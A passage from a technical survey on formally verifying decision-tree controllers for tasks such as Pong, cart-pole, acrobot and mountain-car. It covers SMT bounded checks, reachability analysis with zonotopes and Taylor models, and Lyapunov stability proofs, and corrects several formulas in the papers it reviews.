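Testing for the ball's return rather than the moment of loss also helps. The ball drops one to two units per step, so it will rarely be at height exactly 0 when the state is sampled. A formula that only tested for a state with the ball at height 0 and the paddle elsewhere could miss most lost balls.

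With this formula, Z3 found the 31-node tree's losing run mentioned in the previous section, which starts with the ball near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, each sufficient by itself:

- They added a question at the top of the tree, which makes it choose a safer action in the region where it had chosen badly.
- They left the tree alone and made the paddle 9 units long instead of 8.

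Bastani and colleagues ran the check again after each repair, and Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle changes the plant, which isn't always an option, but the proof with the longer paddle shows that the tree had missed the ball by at most half a unit. The original network did not lose in the run that defeated the tree, and it had scored 250 out of 250 on average over 50 games. They point out that the network may still have other failures, which they could not check for.

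Each check took just under five seconds, despite the number of cases. A 31-node tree has 16 leaves, so there are 16^40, or about 10^48, sequences of leaves over 40 steps. When a solver finds that a few choices contradict each other, it rules out every sequence that contains them, so it doesn't have to go through the sequences one by one. In this game most sequences are probably impossible anyway, since the ball moves in a straight line between bounces.

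### Ten steps of cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues prove much less about their cart-pole controller. They trained a network to keep the pole upright while moving the cart to the right, then distilled it into a three-node tree with one question and two leaves. All four state variables start between −0.05 and 0.05. The pole's deviation from upright must never exceed a bound y_0, whose value the paper doesn't give.

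Their proof covers only ten steps, although the property has no time limit, because they had no invariant for this system. Z3 took 1.5 seconds with the linear approximation of the plant. Two leaves and ten steps give only 1,024 sequences of leaves, so they could also have solved a small linear program for each. The result shows that the encoding works, but the trees of König and colleagues showed that passing ten steps is weak evidence about a controller.

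The printed formula for this property also needs correcting. It is "s_0 is an allowed start, and the deviation never exceeds y_0", and the controller counts as correct if the negation has no solution. But any state outside the start set satisfies the negation. The first "and" should be an implication, so that the formula becomes "if s_0 is an allowed start, the deviation never exceeds y_0".

*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) applied the same ten-step check to a larger kind of controller, a mixture of expert trees, which consists of several trees and a gate that chooses which tree decides in each state. The gate scores each tree by applying the exponential function to a weighted sum of the state variables. SMT solvers handle exponentials badly, but the formula can omit them because only the tree with the highest score decides and the exponential function preserves the order of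 the sums. The formula instead compares the sums directly, using linear inequalities, and the rest of the encoding is unchanged.

The gate lets a very small model use slanted decision boundaries. One such cart-pole controller has two experts with a single leaf each. It pushes right if 2.18p + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω > −1 and left otherwise.

The mixtures Vasic and colleagues checked all passed. With a horizon of ten steps, checking a mixture of two trees took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds, and checking one of eight trees took up to 336 seconds, almost 30 times as long as the slowest two-tree check. The depth of the trees affected the time less than their number did.

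### Finding the safe start states

A bounded check gives one yes-or-no answer for the whole start set, so a single bad start state makes the answer "no" even if the controller works from all the others. An engineer may want to know which start states the controller works from, for example to use a second controller for the rest. In principle, one could cut the start set into small boxes and check each, but the safe states often form a complicated shape, and the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of variables.

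Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019), in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, compute the safe and unsafe regions directly. Their method applies to plants and controllers that are piecewise affine, which means that the state space splits into regions with flat sides and the next state is a linear function plus a constant in each. A tree controller with a plant of this kind qualifies. The user specifies a goal region and a bounded set that the system must not leave. A start state is safe if its run reaches the goal, and unsafe if its run leaves the bounded set first. The method repeats these steps:

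1. Pick a random state that is not yet classified.
2. Simulate the system from there until it reaches the goal, leaves the bounded set, or enters a region that is already classified. If nothing of the kind happens within a time limit, discard the run.
3. Record which piece of the closed loop (which leaf and which piece of the plant) applies at each step.
4. Find a large region around the start state whose states all go through the same sequence of pieces and end in the same classified region as the simulated run.
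5. Add this region, and the regions it passes through on the way, to the safe or the unsafe set.

In this method, the simulation supplies the sequence of leaves, so the solver doesn't have to search for it. With the sequence fixed, each time step is a known affine function, and step 4 of the method becomes a linear program. Its unknowns are the centre x̄ of the region and a matrix G, which describes the region as a stretched and sheared cube. If a time step maps x to Ax + b, the centre moves to Ax̄ + b and G becomes AG. The constraints require each of these regions to stay inside its piece and the last one to lie inside the classified region.

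Suppose the thermostat's goal is the interval from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees. A run from 18.2 degrees passes through 18.7 and 19.2 and reaches the goal at 19.7, with the heating on at all three steps. Another start T does the same if 19.5 ≤ T + 1.5 ≤ 20.5 and if T + 1 is at most 20, so that the heating is still on at the last step. All starts from 18 to 19 degrees meet these conditions, so one simulated run is enough to classify the whole interval. A later run from 17.2 degrees can stop at 18.2, which is already in the safe set, and it adds the starts from 17 to 18. The "trees" in the paper's title are these regions, which branch outwards from the goal, and not decision trees.

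Every region that the method adds is correct, so a user can stop at any time and keep the results so far. Sadraddini and colleagues also prove that the probability of classifying any given state inside the true safe or unsafe region approaches one as the number of rounds grows. The proof assumes that the random picks can land anywhere and that each new region has at least some minimum volume. It doesn't establish how many rounds are necessary. States from which the system neither reaches the goal nor leaves the bounded set stay unclassified however long the method runs.

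They tested the method on an inverted pendulum with a spring-loaded wall on one side. The state has two variables, the angle θ and the angular velocity ω, and the controller applies a torque u between −4 and 4. The plant is

θ′ = θ + 0.01 ω,  ω′ = ω + 0.1 θ + 0.01 u,

and when θ is greater than 0.1, the wall subtracts a further 10(θ − 0.1) from ω′. The angle must stay within ±0.12 and the angular velocity within ±1. The goal is a smaller box, |θ| ≤ 0.05 and |ω| ≤ 0.5, from which a standard linear controller is known to bring the pendulum to rest at the upright position. Some starts are hopeless for every controller. From θ = −0.1 and ω = −1, the pendulum leaves the allowed range at the third step even with full torque in the other direction. Part of the unsafe region is therefore no fault of the tree.

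VIPER produced all the trees by imitating a single network, and their safe and unsafe regions look similar. The smallest tree, of depth 2, has a slightly smaller safe region and a slightly larger unsafe one. All the trees handle the wall well, where a constant torque is enough. They do badly at negative angles with low velocities, where Sadraddini and colleagues think a few constant torques are too coarse for the manoeuvre needed to bring the pendulum back. A yes-or-no check would have returned only "unsafe" and a single failing run for each tree.

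The network behind the trees was too large for the method. Sadraddini and colleagues therefore trained some very small networks separately, but these controlled the pendulum poorly. One had a thin unsafe strip at angles between 0.05 and 0.10 in the middle of a large safe region, so a tiny difference in the start state decides whether the pendulum stays up. Random testing could easily miss this strip. Another network had a region that stayed unclassified, where the pendulum kept hitting the wall and bouncing off.

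Each linear program for the largest network took less than 0.1 seconds on average. Sadraddini and colleagues suggest that the method could be applied to large systems, but an example with two state variables is little evidence for this. The main obstacle, as they acknowledge, is that all states in a region must go through the same pieces in the same order. When the pieces are small or a run crosses many borders, the regions become thin and the method needs very many of them.

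### Long runs, curved motion and gaps between samples

The formula for a bounded check grows linearly with the number of steps, but the number of possible leaf sequences is L^n for a tree with L leaves and n steps. For the five-node cart-pole tree and a benchmark run of 200 steps, the formula has 600 implications, and there are about 10^95 sequences. A solver can rule out most of them early if the system is simple, as in Pong, but this is not guaranteed. Both cart-pole studies stopped at ten steps, and neither measured how solving time grows with the number of steps. An invariant avoids the problem because its check is short, but someone has to find the invariant first.

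Plants with nonlinear dynamics are another difficulty, because SMT solvers handle linear formulas efficiently but sines, cosines and products of variables are much harder for them. A proof for a linear approximation is not a proof for the original equations, however close the two are. Bastani and colleagues suggest enclosing the plant between an upper and a lower piecewise-linear bound. For example, for angles up to 0.06 radians, sin θ differs from θ by at most 0.000036. The formula can then use θ + e in place of sin θ, where e is an extra unknown between −0.000036 and 0.000036. The formula stays linear, and because it covers every possible error, a proof also holds for the true sine. However, the solver may combine errors that never occur together and report a false counterexample. A pole that swings all the way round also needs many linear pieces, and each one multiplies the number of implications.

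Finally, the formula contains only the states at the sampling instants. Schilling and colleagues criticise the approach because it requires turning a continuous system into a discrete one, which weakens the guarantee. Leaving out the states between samples makes no difference for the thermostat, because a temperature that rises or falls steadily between two samples stays between the two sampled values. But a pole's angle can peak between samples. Sadraddini and colleagues stretch their regions in the direction of motion to include the states in between, but they describe this as an approximation.

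A safety margin can extend a bound proved at the samples to the times between them if the speed has a known limit. If the pole never turns faster than 1 radian per second, then within a control period of 0.02 seconds its angle can exceed the larger of the two sampled values by at most 0.01 radians. Proving a bound of 0.05 radians at the samples would then guarantee 0.06 at all times. But the speed limit must also hold between samples, and a controller that always keeps the angle within 0.06 may still exceed 0.05 at a sample, so the tighter bound can't always be proved. To avoid such margins, a method has to follow the plant's motion in continuous time, as the algorithm of Schilling and colleagues does.

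## How are sets of states followed through the tree and the plant?

Reachability analysis computes all the states that the closed loop can be in, instead of searching for a single failing run. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) reviews the most common method, which starts with the set of all allowed start states and moves the whole set forward in time step by step. For a tree controller, each step uses the tree's tests to split the set into pieces that each have a single action, then follows each piece through the plant for one control period. Schilling and colleagues describe their version as the first that handles trees in continuous time.

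The algorithm keeps a list of pairs, each made up of a set of states and a time. At first the list contains only the start set at time 0. The algorithm then repeats these steps until the list is empty:

1. Take a pair (X, t) from the list. If t has reached the time limit, discard the pair.
2. Send X down the tree to get pieces with one action each.
3. For each piece, compute a set Y of all states it passes through during the next control period, and a set Z of the states at the end of that period.
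4. Add Y to the record of reachable states and put the pair (Z, t + τ) on the list.

At the end, the record contains every state that any run can reach within the time limit. If it contains no error state, the system is safe within that limit. For a reach-avoid property, the final sets must also lie inside the goal, and the algorithm treats a run that has reached the goal as staying there.

In step 2, the algorithm compares the set with one question at a time. At the question "is x_i ≤ c?", there are three cases:

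- If x_i ≤ c for every state in the set, the whole set takes the "yes" branch.
- If x_i > c for every state, the whole set takes the "no" branch.
- If the set straddles the split, the algorithm cuts it there and sends one part down each branch.

In the first two cases, the algorithm does not explore the other branch. It can also avoid cutting a set that reaches several leaves if they all have the same action, because the plant then moves every state in the set in the same way.

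Schilling and colleagues prove that the record is a sound over-approximation if neither the cutting nor the moving loses any states, and that it is exactly the reachable set if both operations are exact. All false alarms therefore come from these two operations.

### The first cut of the cart-pole set

In a simplified example by Schilling and colleagues, the cart starts at rest in the centre, and θ and ω each lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The tree first tests whether θ ≤ −0.014. This value lies inside the range of θ, so the algorithm cuts the set in two. The part with θ ≤ −0.014 reaches leaf 1, where the tree pushes left. For the other part, the tree next tests whether ω ≤ −0.201. The lowest angular velocity in this part is −0.05, so the test is false for all of it. The whole part therefore reaches leaf 3 without another cut, and the tree pushes right.

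Near the upright position, the pole's angular acceleration is close to 8.74 θ − 8.11 u. With this approximation, the two pieces move as follows in the first control period:

| | Piece A (push left) | Piece B (push right) |
|---|---|---|
| θ at the start | −0.050 to −0.014 | −0.014 to 0.050 |
| ω at the start | −0.050 to 0.050 | −0.050 to 0.050 |
| θ after 0.02 s | −0.049 to −0.011 | −0.017 to 0.049 |
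| ω after 0.02 s | 0.103 to 0.210 | −0.215 to −0.103 |

Every pole in piece A now swings to the right, and every pole in piece B swings to the left. Two poles that started on either side of the cut, with almost the same angle and the same angular velocity, now differ in angular velocity by more than 0.3 radians per second. The algorithm has to follow the pieces separately because a single set around both would include poles at rest, which no run reaches at this time.

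At the second decision, both pieces straddle the split on θ again. The tree cuts piece A in two and piece B in three, because part of B also straddles the split on ω. There are now five pieces. If every piece split in two at each of the 25 decisions in the first half second, there would be more than 33 million. The real number is much lower because many pieces don't straddle a split. The algorithm can also drop a piece that lies inside other pieces it is following.

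Trying to keep the number of pieces down by joining all those with the same action often fails. Schilling (2023) shows why in *Verification of AI-controlled systems*, a talk on this work. Suppose a tree chooses one action when x_1 and x_2 have the same sign and another when their signs differ. The tree then splits a set around the origin into four quarters. The two quarters with the same action touch only at a corner, so any simple set that contains both also contains much of the other two.

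### Between two samples

In the cart-pole run that starts at θ = 0.05 and ω = 0.05, the tree pushes right, which slows the pole's swing to the right and then reverses it. The angle peaks at 0.0502 about 0.0065 seconds after the start, then falls to 0.0495 by the next sample. If the limit were 0.0501, this run would satisfy it at both samples and violate it between them.

If the acceleration has a constant size a, the peak can exceed the larger of the two sampled values by at most aτ²/8. The excess is largest when both samples have the same value and the peak is halfway between them. For the cart-pole, it is only about 0.0004 radians. But it grows with the square of the control period, so checking only the samples is most dangerous for slow controllers. If the controller decided every 0.2 seconds, the peak could exceed both samples by 0.04 radians, two thirds of the allowed angle.

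Schilling and colleagues avoid this problem by describing the motion as a polynomial in the start state and the time. For the pole's angle, the polynomial up to the second power of t is

θ(t) ≈ θ_0 + ω_0 t + ½ (8.74 θ_0 − 8.11 u) t².

To get the set Y for piece B, the algorithm substitutes the whole interval from 0 to 0.02 for t, along with the ranges of θ_0 and ω_0. The simplest calculation bounds each term separately and adds the bounds. The first term lies between −0.014 and 0.05, the second between −0.001 and 0.001, and the third between −0.0017 and 0. The angle therefore stays between −0.017 and 0.051 during the whole period, within the bound of 0.06. The true maximum is 0.0502, so the calculated range is slightly too wide, but it includes every angle that can occur.

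To get Z, the algorithm substitutes t = 0.02, which gives the range from −0.017 to 0.049 in the table. It carries only Z forward to the next decision and uses the looser set Y just to check safety, so Y's error doesn't accumulate.

### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

The algorithm must store each set of states in some representation. The choice of representation determines where the algorithm loses precision, because no common representation allows sets to be both cut and moved exactly.

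A box has one interval for each variable. An axis-aligned split cuts a box into two smaller boxes, so this step is exact. But the plant usually turns a box into a slanted or curved shape, and the algorithm has to enclose that shape in a new axis-aligned box.

A zonotope can be slanted. It consists of a centre and several vectors, called generators. Its points are the centre plus every combination of the generators with factors between −1 and 1. Piece B starts with the centre (0.018, 0) and the generators (0.032, 0) and (0, 0.05), where the first number is the angle and the second the angular velocity. A linear plant transforms the centre and each generator separately, and the result is still a zonotope. After one control period, piece B has a centre near (0.016, −0.159) and the generators (0.032, 0.006) and (0.001, 0.050), which describe a slightly slanted parallelogram. The cuts are harder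 to handle, because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre and cutting off one side usually destroys the symmetry. The algorithm then has to enclose each part in a new zonotope that is larger than the part itself.

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder, that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. The formula for the pole's angle is the polynomial part of such a model, and the terms it omits amount to at most a few millionths of a radian per control period. Because polynomials can curve, a Taylor model follows nonlinear motion closely. *TERA* (2026), a tool that uses Taylor models for reachability, also has to control how the computer rounds numbers, since a rounding error could otherwise leave the true state outside the enclosure. Cuts are also awkward with Taylor models, because the polynomial is defined over a box of start states and the condition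 "θ(t) ≤ −0.014" selects a part of that box with a slanted or curved edge.

| Representation | Cut at "x_i ≤ c" | Move through a linear plant | Move through a nonlinear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | exact | loses the slant | loses slant and curvature |
| Zonotope | enlarges the parts | exact at the sample | loses the curvature |
| Taylor model | enlarges the parts | small remainder | small remainder |

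Schilling and colleagues use Taylor models for the motion. When a set needs cutting, they put a box around the whole set and cut the box. On piece B at the second decision, the true set is a parallelogram that fills about 87% of its box. The remaining 13% consists of states that no run reaches, such as θ = 0.049 with ω = −0.21. Cutting the whole box is also less precise than cutting the parallelogram and then boxing each part. In the part with θ ≤ −0.014, the true values of ω end at about −0.115, but the cut box extends to −0.103.

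These errors build up over many steps, which is known as the wrapping effect. Schilling and colleagues found that the Taylor models are usually precise and that most of the error comes from cuts. *TERA* includes a technique called shrink-wrapping to reduce the wrapping effect over long runs, but it addresses the error from the motion, which is the smaller problem for trees.

König and colleagues work in discrete time and choose the representation to suit the system. They use boxes for CartPole, where the trees switch actions often and cuts dominate. For the car in the valley they use zonotopes, because position and velocity depend strongly on each other. They find that a CartPole box exceeds the smallest possible box by at most 0.02% in a typical step. Because this compares one box with another, it leaves out the empty corners that every box around a slanted set has.

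Another of their tests shows that the error does affect the results. They took CartPole trees that had failed verification at some step, cut the part of the start set responsible into 16 smaller boxes, and verified each separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the small boxes passed the step at which the large one had failed. The original failure in those cases was therefore a false alarm, although the tree could still fail at a later step. Schilling and colleagues also recommend cutting up the start set. If the pieces are small enough, each will often lie entirely on one side of a split and need no cut there, but each piece needs its own analysis.

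Some representations can handle both operations. Kochdumper and Althoff (2020), in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes*, list which operations each kind of set supports. Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models each lack some of these operations, and none can represent the union of two arbitrary sets. Their new type adds polynomial equations to a curved zonotope and supports every operation on the list, including intersection, union and quadratic maps. Schilling and colleagues plan to use it for trees. Exact cuts would remove the largest source of error, but the description of a set would grow with every cut, and they switched to boxes partly to prevent such growth.

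*Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to follow sets of states exactly through a controller that applies a different linear rule in each region. A hybrid zonotope has some factors that can only take one of two values, so a single description with n of these factors can represent up to 2^n separate pieces without listing them. Checking whether the set contains an error state still requires solving an optimisation problem with n yes-or-no choices, and the time this takes depends mainly on n. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) extends the idea to nonlinear plants.

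### From half a second to all time

The basic algorithm stops at a time limit, which for the cart-pole is half a second, or 25 control periods. To extend the proof to all time, Schilling and colleagues use a fixpoint test, which checks whether a control period leads only to states that the algorithm has already followed. If so, there is nothing left to explore.

The thermostat from the previous section shows how this works. It heats by 0.5 degrees per step at or below 20 degrees and cools by 0.5 above. Start with all temperatures from 19.7 to 20.3:

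| Step | Pieces |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.7 to 20.3 |
| 1 | 20.2 to 20.5 (after heating), 19.5 to 19.8 (after cooling) |
| 2 | 19.7 to 20.0 (after cooling), 20.0 to 20.3 (after heating) |

Both pieces at step 2 lie inside the start set, so every later temperature lies in one of the sets from steps 0 and 1. Together these sets cover the range from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees. This range is the invariant that someone had to supply to the solver in the previous section, but here the algorithm finds it as a by-product.

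With over-approximated sets, the test needs an extra condition. Suppose the set at step 5 lies inside the set at step 2. The argument then continues from step 2, so the set at step 3 must contain the successors of every state in set 2, including states that no real run reaches at step 2. A method that computed each set afresh from the start set might not meet this condition, because set 3 might contain only the successors of states that real runs reach. The algorithm of Schilling and colleagues meets it because it computes each set from the whole of the previous one.

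Checking whether a Taylor model lies inside a union of other Taylor models is difficult, so the program runs the test only right after a cut, when the pieces are boxes and easy to compare. No test of this kind can succeed for every safe system, because Schilling and colleagues prove that the general question without a time limit is undecidable. If the test never succeeds, the proof still holds up to the time limit.

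For the cart-pole, the test succeeded only for the angle and angular velocity. This is enough to show that the pole stays within its bound forever, because its motion under this tree doesn't depend on the cart's position or velocity. Schilling and colleagues call this infinite-time stability, but in the terms of the first section it is an invariant, since the pole never settles.

### Cart-pole, acrobot and mountain-car

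Schilling and colleagues tested the method on three standard control problems with small distilled trees, and on a larger quadrotor tree. The results for the small trees are:

| System | Nodes in the tree | Proven result | Time in the paper's table | Time in its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5 | the angle stays within ±0.06 radians | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | the free end reaches the goal height | 101 s | 100 s |
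| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | the free end reaches the goal height | 113 s | 112 s |
| Mountain-car | 9 | the car reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 s | 16 s |

The table and the text give times for the cart-pole and the mountain-car that differ by a factor of more than two, with no explanation. The table's figures are probably better, because they are averages over ten runs and Schilling's talk repeats them. Either way, each proof took less than two minutes on a laptop.

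The cart-pole proof covers both start sets from the first section. Schilling and colleagues note that some simulated runs come close to the upper limit. This happens because the tree pushes left whenever θ is at or below −0.014, no matter how fast the pole is already swinging back. By the approximate equations, a pole that starts at −0.05 can be swinging right at about 0.9 radians per second by the time the tree reverses its push, and it then turns around only at about 0.056. An over-approximation 0.004 radians too large at that moment would cause a false alarm.

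The acrobot has two links, hinged end to end and hanging from a fixed pivot. The controller applies a torque to swing the free end up to a given height. The state is the two angles and their velocities, and the motion is strongly nonlinear. Both trees test only the velocities and use only two actions, full torque in either direction. The proofs cover up to 100 time units, with a decision every 0.2 units, so they are much longer than the bounded part of the cart-pole proof.

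However, the start set is only a single state and a small box near it, in which each angle varies by 0.001 radians (about 0.06 degrees) and both links are at rest. An engineer could learn nearly as much by simulating a few runs from such a small set, but would not get the guarantee. The result shows that the method can follow complicated motion for a long time without losing precision, but it doesn't show that the tree works from other positions.

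The algorithm also has an extra step for the acrobot, whose trees receive the sines and cosines of the angles instead of the angles. It transforms the set, sends it down the tree and transforms the pieces back. If no cut was necessary, it keeps the original set. If a transformation has no inverse, it keeps the original set for every action that occurs, which is sound but imprecise. The inverse printed in the paper for the acrobot is wrong, because it computes both angles from the sine and cosine of the first one and its arccosine loses the sign. For these two trees the step is unnecessary, as Schilling and colleagues acknowledge, because the velocities pass through the transformation unchanged.

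The mountain-car is the underpowered car in the valley from the first section, which has to roll back and forth to gain speed. It moves in discrete steps:

v′ = v + 0.001 (u − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3x),  x′ = x + v′,

where x is the position, v is the velocity, and u is 0 for left, 1 for no push and 2 for right. The engine changes the velocity by at most 0.001 per step, whereas the slope can change it by up to 0.0025. The car starts at rest between −0.505 and −0.445. Every run reaches the top within 132 steps, well below the limit of 200. The standard version of the problem allows any start from −0.6 to −0.4, so the proof covers 30% of that range. König and colleagues later proved trees safe for the full range in a version with continuous actions, after further training on the cases that had failed.

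### A general tool on the same problems

A plant with a tree controller is a special case of a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between several modes with different equations of motion. Tools for hybrid automata have existed for a long time, so Schilling and colleagues tested whether trees need their own algorithm by translating their systems into hybrid automata. The cart-pole model has a clock and one mode for each push. Whenever the clock reaches 0.02, the system can enter any mode whose condition the state satisfies. The condition for pushing left is "θ ≤ −0.014, or θ > −0.014 and ω ≤ −0.201".

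They tried JuliaReach, an established reachability tool, on these models, and it failed on all of them. Each time it got stuck at the first cut, and they stopped it after several minutes without progress. On the cart-pole, it completed the first four control periods in 22 seconds, then stalled in the fifth and reported numerical instability. This run probably began from a smaller start set than the one described above, which already needs a cut at the first decision.

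The tree algorithm uses JuliaReach's method for computing the motion, so the difference must come mainly from how the two programs handle the decisions. A general tool has to check every possible switch and intersect the set with a complicated condition each time. The tree algorithm checks only at the sampling instants, tests one simple condition at a time and skips branches that the set doesn't enter. Still, Schilling and colleagues tried only one general tool and one way of translating the systems. Another tool or translation might have done better, so the comparison is weak support for their claim to have the first feasible solution.

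### Which systems are still too hard

All the trees in these experiments have fewer than ten nodes, except the quadrotor tree, which has 177. Schilling and colleagues argue that the number of nodes is a poor measure of difficulty, because many leaves may share an action or never be used. In their experience, the number of times a set straddles a split matters more. This fits how the algorithm works, since each crossing adds pieces and enlarges them. So one can't predict from the tree alone how hard a proof will be. A five-node tree that switches constantly may be harder to verify than a large tree whose runs stay in a few leaves.

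The fixpoint test doesn't apply when the plant's equations change over time, because returning to an earlier set of states no longer means that the same future follows. The method also can't prove that a controller is unsafe, because an overlap with the error set may be a false alarm. Schilling and colleagues suggest adding under-approximations, which are sets containing only states that some run reaches. An overlap between such a set and the error set would prove the controller unsafe.

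They also acknowledge that their control tasks are simple enough not to need a decision tree. In a preliminary attempt, they could not verify a tree for a harder version of the cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down and the controller must swing it up before balancing it.

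## Can stability and other long-run properties be proved?

The five-node cart-pole tree provably keeps the angle within a bound, but stability requires more than that. Every run from some region around the target must converge to the target. Bastani and colleagues call this region the region of attraction. Textbook definitions also require runs that start close to the target to stay close as they converge.

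If a tree has only a few fixed actions, a run can converge to the target only if one of those actions leaves the system at rest there. The cart-pole tree has no such action. In one control period, a push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.162 radians per second, while gravity changes it by at most 0.011 if the angle stays within its bound. At least one of any two consecutive samples must therefore have an angular velocity of magnitude 0.075 or more.

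Adding a leaf that applies no force near the upright position wouldn't help, because any small lean would then grow. Fixed actions are enough only if the plant settles at the target by itself under one of them, as a hanging pendulum with friction does when no force is applied.

A leaf that holds a linear function of the state can push less as the pole approaches the target. Near the upright position, the pole's acceleration is about 8.74θ − 8.11u, so setting u = 1.32θ + 0.37ω makes it about −2θ − 3ω. The pole then behaves like a weight on a damped spring and comes to rest upright. The function must be exactly zero at the target, but ordinary regression usually adds a constant, which would move the resting point.

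A weaker goal is more realistic for trees with fixed actions. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) defines approximate stability, which requires the system to reach a small ball around the target in finite time. The definition was meant for neural controllers, but a tree that keeps switching near the target could also satisfy it.

### Lyapunov functions and sums of squares

The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to each state, much like an energy. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and decreasing along every run until the run reaches the target. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) points out that one can check this using only the direction of change at each state, without reasoning about runs of many steps.

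For the damped pole, one such function is

V = 5θ² + 2θω + ω² = 4θ² + (θ + ω)².

The second form shows that V is positive except at the target, θ = ω = 0. Since θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = −2θ − 3ω, the rate of change of V is −4θ² − 4ω², which is negative except at the target. The upright position is therefore stable for this linear model.

Both conditions were easy to check because each expression is a sum of squares or the negative of one. Deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial is ever negative is very hard, but if the polynomial has few variables and a low degree, a solver can efficiently search for a way to write it as a sum of squares. The method is sound but incomplete, because some nonnegative polynomials aren't sums of squares.

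Bastani and colleagues apply it in two steps:

1. They approximate the closed loop near the target by a linear system ṡ = As and search for a matrix P such that sᵀPs ≥ ‖s‖² and sᵀPAs ≤ −‖s‖² for every state s. Here ‖s‖² is the sum of the squared state variables. The function V(s) = sᵀPs is then positive and falls along the runs of the linear system.
2. They keep P, go back to the nonlinear closed loop ṡ = f(s), and search for the largest level ρ such that V still falls at every state with V(s) < ρ.

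For the second step, the solver chooses ρ and another matrix Λ such that, for every s,

(sᵀΛs)(sᵀP f(s)) + (ρ − sᵀPs) ‖s‖² ≤ 0 and sᵀΛs ≥ 0.

If V(s) is below ρ and s isn't the target, the second term is positive. The first term must then be negative, so V falls at s. The paper's explanation swaps the cases above and below ρ, but its formula is correct.

### A stable tree with three nodes

Imitating a network had not produced a stable cart-pole tree, so Bastani and colleagues used a linear-quadratic regulator as the teacher instead. This regulator minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared pushes, and for a linear plant its action is a linear function of the state. Because the cart-pole is nonlinear, they used an iterative version that plans 50 steps ahead, and switched to the plain version within 0.05 of the target to save time. The tree they trained on the teacher's actions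 has one question and two leaves, each with a linear function.

The second step took 3.9 seconds and gave ρ = 3.75. According to the paper, this shows that every run converges to the target if all four state variables start within 0.03 of it. Another method, which checks the Lyapunov conditions at a grid of states, ran for more than ten minutes and verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume, or about 1/5,600 of the width in each of the four dimensions.

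The ±0.03 box is small, filling 13% of the ±0.05 start set that the same paper uses for its ten-step safety check, although the full region of attraction extends beyond the box. The proof also uses only one of the two leaves, the one that contains the target, so it is a proof about one linear controller.

The proof simplifies a real cart-pole in two ways. First, it approximates the true equations with a polynomial of degree five. This matters little close to the target, because the neglected terms contain at least the sixth power of a number below 0.03. Second, it assumes that the controller adjusts its push continuously, whereas a digital controller holds each push for a control period. For the linear leaf above, holding the push for longer than about 0.8 seconds would make the upright position unstable. A period of 0.02 seconds is far below that limit, but the proof doesn't cover it.

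The stability of neural controllers can now be verified without enumeration, the only method Bastani and colleagues knew of in 2018. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* does it by solving mixed-integer linear programs, and *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* verifies the Lyapunov condition over a whole region of states.

### When a run leaves the central leaf

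The argument has a gap. Bastani and colleagues compute a region of attraction for the central leaf's linear function as if it applied everywhere, then take the part inside the leaf's box as the tree's region of attraction. But a run can start inside the box and leave it before settling, and another leaf then takes control.

Suppose the linear leaf from the example applies only for θ ≤ 0.05, and the pole starts at θ = 0.04 with ω = 0.1. If the linear function applied everywhere, the pole would swing out to 0.058 after 0.44 seconds and then return to rest. With the tree, the pole crosses the split after 0.13 seconds, still moving to the right. If the leaf on the other side applies no force, the pole falls.

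The argument works if we restrict it to a level set of V (all states with V(s) ≤ r) that fits entirely inside the leaf's box. V falls along every run, so a run that starts in the level set stays there. The system therefore never leaves the leaf, and the leaf's linear function continues to apply.

To find the largest safe r, we need to know how far the level set extends along each variable. Let e_i be the vector that picks out variable i, so that s_i = e_iᵀs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

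s_i² = (e_iᵀ P^(−1/2) · P^(1/2) s)² ≤ (P⁻¹)_ii · sᵀPs ≤ (P⁻¹)_ii · r,

where (P⁻¹)_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of P. Some state in the level set reaches this limit, so the bound can't be improved. If a face of the box lies at distance t_i from the target along variable i, the level set stays on the right side of it when

r ≤ t_i² / (P⁻¹)_ii.

The safe level is the smallest of these values over all the faces, and it must also stay below ρ. At a face that belongs to the neighbouring leaf, r has to be strictly smaller.

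In the example, P has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1), and (P⁻¹)₁₁ is 1/4. The face at 0.05 limits r to at most 0.05² × 4 = 0.01. The bad start has V = 0.026, so the corrected region excludes it. A pole at rest at θ = 0.04 has V = 0.008 and is safe.

The three-node tree has a single split, so only one inequality needs checking. The paper gives neither P nor the split's threshold, so the corrected region is unknown. The first step of the method guarantees that (P⁻¹)_ii is at most 1, so every level up to t² fits, where t is the distance from the target to the split. The full level of 3.75 would therefore fit if the split were at least 1.94 from the target. If the split is closer, whether that level fits depends on P. The tree is stable in some region around the target as long as the target doesn't lie on the split, but confirming the claimed 0.03 requires checking the inequality.

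Bastani and colleagues suggest training the tree to split farther from the target. By the corrected formula, doubling the distance to the nearest face quadruples the allowed level, until ρ limits it.

### Copying a predictive controller

In *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees*, Ren, Mao and colleagues (2025) give a stability proof that covers all the leaves. They train trees to imitate model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead at every decision but applies only the first action of the plan. For a linear plant with limits on its states and actions, model predictive control amounts to a different linear rule in each of finitely many flat-sided regions, so a tree with slanted splits and linear leaves can reproduce it exactly.

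In a test with two state variables, the predictive controller has three regions, and a tree of depth two reproduced it with no measurable loss. With four state variables, it has 58,227 regions, so an exact tree needs a depth of at least 16. Ren and colleagues instead trained a tree of depth eight, which has at most 256 leaves and performed 0.46% worse in simulation.

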